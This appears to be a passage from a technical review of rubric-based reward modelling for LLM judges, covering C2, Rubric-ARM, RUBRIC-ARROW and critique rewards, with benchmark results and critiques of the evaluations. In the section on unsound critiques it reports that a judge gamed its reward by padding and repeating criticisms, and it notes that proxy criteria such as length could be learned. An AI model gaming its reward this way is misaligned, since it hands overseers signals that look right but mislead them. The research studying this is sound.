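Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, labels a rubric by what it does to a verdict. An untrained base model judges each training pair without a rubric, and then again with each of 16 rubrics that it has written for that pair. The researchers measure how strongly the model favours the right answer by the margin

$$m = \log p(\text{right answer}) - \log p(\text{wrong answer})$$

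If $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric and $m(r)$ the margin with rubric $r$, then

$$r \text{ is helpful if } m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset), \qquad r \text{ is misleading if } m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer a 60% probability without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still picks the right answer, though less confidently. For each pair, the researchers keep the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one.

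If the 16 rubrics didn't include both some that led the model to the right answer and some that led it to the wrong one, the model wrote more, up to five more times. It produced both kinds for 98% of the pairs with Tulu3 and 93% with Qwen3.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained two copies of the base model, one as a writer and one as a judge. The writer learned by direct preference optimization to produce the helpful rubric over the misleading one. The judge trained on pairs with no rubric, with the helpful rubric and with the misleading one. When given a rubric, it first had to label it helpful or misleading. The reward was 0.6 for a correct verdict, 0.3 for a correct rubric label and 0.1 for the right format, and each failure subtracted the amount that success would have added.

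After training, the writer reads the prompt and both answers and writes a rubric. If the judge classifies the rubric as misleading, it compares the answers without the rubric.

### What the same preferences taught

The scores below are average accuracies on four tests: RewardBench, its harder successor RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.3 | 75.0 |
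| Reasoning reward model | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same, with its own rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| Same, with a 32-billion-parameter model's rubrics | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

Self-written rubrics hurt the Tulu3 judge but slightly helped the Qwen3 one. After C2 training, the Qwen3 judge matched the ordinary judge that received rubrics from a model four times its size, while the Tulu3 judge fell far short of this. The comparison slightly favours C2 because the ordinary judge had never trained with rubrics. Still, the small Qwen3 writer's rubrics improved after training, with GPT-5's average rating rising from 3.15 to 3.52, close to the larger model's 3.62.

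The ordinary reasoning reward model and C2 learned from the same 5,000 preferences with about the same amount of training computation. C2 beat the ordinary model by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and 3.8 with Qwen3. Because C2 writes about 2.4 times as much text per judgment, the researchers also gave the ordinary model 2.5 times as many attempts and took a majority vote. C2 still led by about two to three points on RewardBench.

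The advantage carried over to trained policies. Kawabata and Sugawara used each judge to label 20,000 pairs of answers and trained the base model on them by direct preference optimization. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the Tulu3 policy scored 25.0 with C2's labels and 19.0 with the ordinary judge's. The Qwen3 policies scored 40.9 and 38.2, respectively.

Much of the gain came from learning when to ignore a rubric. The full Qwen3 version of C2 averaged 83.5 across three of the four tests. This fell to 82.0 with an untrained writer and to 81.2 with a trained writer and an ordinary judge. It fell furthest, to 80.7, when the misleading rubrics were left out of training. In another test, where nine out of ten pairs came with bad rubrics, the ordinary Qwen3 judge was right 52% of the time and C2 was right 70% of the time. The Tulu3 version of C2 sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and it did slightly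 worse than the ordinary judge when most of the rubrics were good.

### Training the writer and the judge in turn

C2 sorts its rubrics once, before training. Rubric-ARM, introduced by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, keeps improving both the rubric writer and the judge by training them in turn. The writer sees only the prompt, and the judge reads the rubric and both answers.

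Training alternates between the two models. While the writer is frozen, the judge receives a reward of 1 for picking the preferred answer, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion in the required format. While the judge is frozen, the writer receives 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer using the writer's rubric and 0 otherwise. The judge is trained first because an unreliable judge would give the writer a noisy reward. Reversing the order lowered the average score on ten tests from 74.8 to 72.4.

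*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a related method, scores each answer separately, which makes it easier to use as a reward for a policy. The score for a criterion is the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", and the total is a weighted average of these scores. A preference label only ranks two answers, so the judge's reward for scoring one answer depends on the scores it gives the other. Suppose the judge scores the preferred answer twice, at 0.6 and 0.2 (average 0.4), and the rejected answer twice, at 0.5 and 0.1 (average 0.3). The judge is rewarded for the 0.6 because it is above the rejected answer's average, and for the 0.1 because it is below the preferred answer's average. It gets nothing for the other two scores. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if its rubric puts the preferred answer ahead, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

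Rubric-ARM scored 74.8, 4.7 points above Rubric-RM, an earlier model that learned only by imitating synthetic rubrics and judgments. Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of the preferences more directly, with a model that scored 69.3 after imitation and 73.1 after the alternating stage, which used only preferences. But both methods depend heavily on imitation, since Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, scored 58.9 when prompted to write rubrics and judge with them. Language models wrote the rubrics used for imitation, and GPT-5-mini supplied Jiang and colleagues' criterion labels, so the preferences improved criteria that other models had already provided.

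These gains are not measured against a preference reward model trained on the same pairs. The reasoning judges in the comparison, the best of which scored 61.7 at a similar size, came from other teams and were trained on other data. C2 provides better evidence here because it compares its method with its own reasoning reward model.

The results for trained policies give a rougher comparison. Each row below gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after one round of direct preference optimization. The Arena-Hard scores are corrected for style and the AlpacaEval scores for length.

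| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a preference reward model | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklists from a large model | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 59.5 | 42.5 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 54.3 | 45.7 |

The policies trained with learned criteria beat both the Skywork policy and the checklist policy of Viswanathan and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues copied the first three rows from earlier work, and such scores can change when a test is rerun. When they reran another test, InFoBench, on the starting model, it scored 76.0 instead of the published 78.1. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning against several rewards. The policy trained with RUBRIC-ARROW averaged 65.4 over six scores, and the one trained with Skywork averaged 63.0.

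### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

All of these methods reward a judge for naming the preferred answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that this reward is a poor guide to sound judgment because there are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. If a judge reasons soundly about 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses.

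The researchers tested this on validation pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained each choice. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match the annotator's. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts. On 500 mathematics problems, however, models almost never reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Mathematics may be less of an exception than this suggests, since the answer-only policy in the grade-school experiment made a wrong step in about a fifth of its solutions with correct answers.

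To check the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini agreed with 45 of these labels when it compared each critique with the annotator's main points, but with only 36 when it judged the critique without the annotator's comment. A judge can still have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention, and HelpSteer3's explanations are short, so the shares of flawed critiques are probably somewhat too high.

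Their remedy adds a bonus for reasoning that matches the annotator's:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. $F_1$ combines the share of the judge's main points that the annotator also made with the share of the annotator's points that the judge made. If the judge makes three points and the annotator makes two, sharing one point gives an $F_1$ of 0.4 and no bonus, while sharing two gives an $F_1$ of 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus.

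The researchers first rewarded the judge only for the share of the annotator's points it found, and it learned to list as many criticisms as it could. Even with $F_1$ as the reward, long training led the judge to repeat the same criticism, so they told the model doing the comparison to check for repetition.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human explanations. A second model, trained on these pairs to predict the reward for a critique, supplied the bonus for the rest. The researchers kept updating this model because the judge's critiques changed during training. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus only to pairs with explanations worked worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards.

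The 7-billion-parameter judge was more accurate with the bonus than without it on all seven test sets, averaging 63.4% compared with 61.6%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers using only a judge's critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were correct with critiques from the bonus-trained judge and 82.3% with those from the verdict-only judge. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a critique resembles an annotator's.

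Written explanations had lowered accuracy on HelpSteer2, where a model learned to copy them before choosing an answer. Here the judge writes its own critique and is rewarded for covering the main points, which may explain the better result. But this approach needs annotators to explain tens of thousands of choices, work that learning criteria from preferences was supposed to avoid.

### Does a predictive criterion explain the choice?

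Rewarding a criterion writer only for the right verdict does not favor the rater's real criterion over another that gives the same verdict. For example, if raters like complete answers, and complete answers are usually longer, then "Does it cover every part of the question?" and "Does it explain things at length?" will earn the writer almost the same reward. But only the second criterion favors a long answer that misses part of the question, and a policy trained on it will learn to write such answers.

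C2's check on its rubrics doesn't solve this problem. The judge learns to call a rubric helpful if it led the base model to the right verdict, even if the criteria are unsound. C2's rubric writer also sees both answers, so it can write a criterion that happens to fit one of them and in effect pass its own verdict to the judge.

Kawabata and Sugawara read 80 rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 writer and 80 from the trained one without knowing which was which. The share with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share with only vague criteria fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. But the share with requirements that went beyond the prompt rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. They think the writer sometimes adds such requirements to sharpen the difference between the answers. The comparison shows that most criteria suited the prompt better after training, but not that they were the reasons an answer was preferred.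 In UltraFeedback, moreover, an AI model chose the preferred answers.

The models that write criteria in Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW see only the prompt, so they can't tailor the criteria to the answers. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this restriction needn't reduce accuracy. Qwen3-Max, a large model, scored answers using criteria that it wrote either for each answer or once for the whole prompt. The shared criteria were slightly more accurate on all three tests, with the largest lead on RM-Bench (83.0% against 81.5%), which has six answers per prompt. A model that sees only the prompt can still learn a bias that runs through the whole data set, such as a preference for longer answers.

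The way Hu and colleagues chose their training data also suggests that criteria don't account for every preference. For about 12,000 preference pairs, Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria per prompt and scored both answers three times with each set. The researchers kept only the roughly 5,700 pairs where, with at least one set, every score for the preferred answer was higher than every score for the other. They had chosen pairs that a small model found difficult, and some of the labels may have been wrong. But discarding the pairs that failed also removes any choices that people made for reasons the criteria missed.

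The other studies tested their judges on unfamiliar material. On a test of preferences in creative writing, a field that none of the compared judges had trained on, Rubric-ARM was right 63.2% of the time and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Jiang and colleagues had reward models pick the best answer to each of 100 prompts from a growing number of candidates. Skywork's choices began to get worse beyond eight candidates, while RUBRIC-ARROW's stayed close to the best available. A bad proxy for quality should do worse as the number of candidates grows, so this is some evidence that the learned criteria are sensible. However, a large language model using the test's own rubrics decided which answers were best.

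Of these checks, only the Alibaba researchers' comparison uses what the raters wrote, and people's explanations may leave out some of the reasons for their choices. A stronger test would change an answer so that it fails one learned criterion and nothing else, then ask the same raters to choose again. An easier test could use data sets with both kinds of label. With PrivacyAlign, for example, a researcher could hide the annotators' marks for leaks and omissions, learn criteria from the preferences alone, and count how often the learned criteria identify the same faults.
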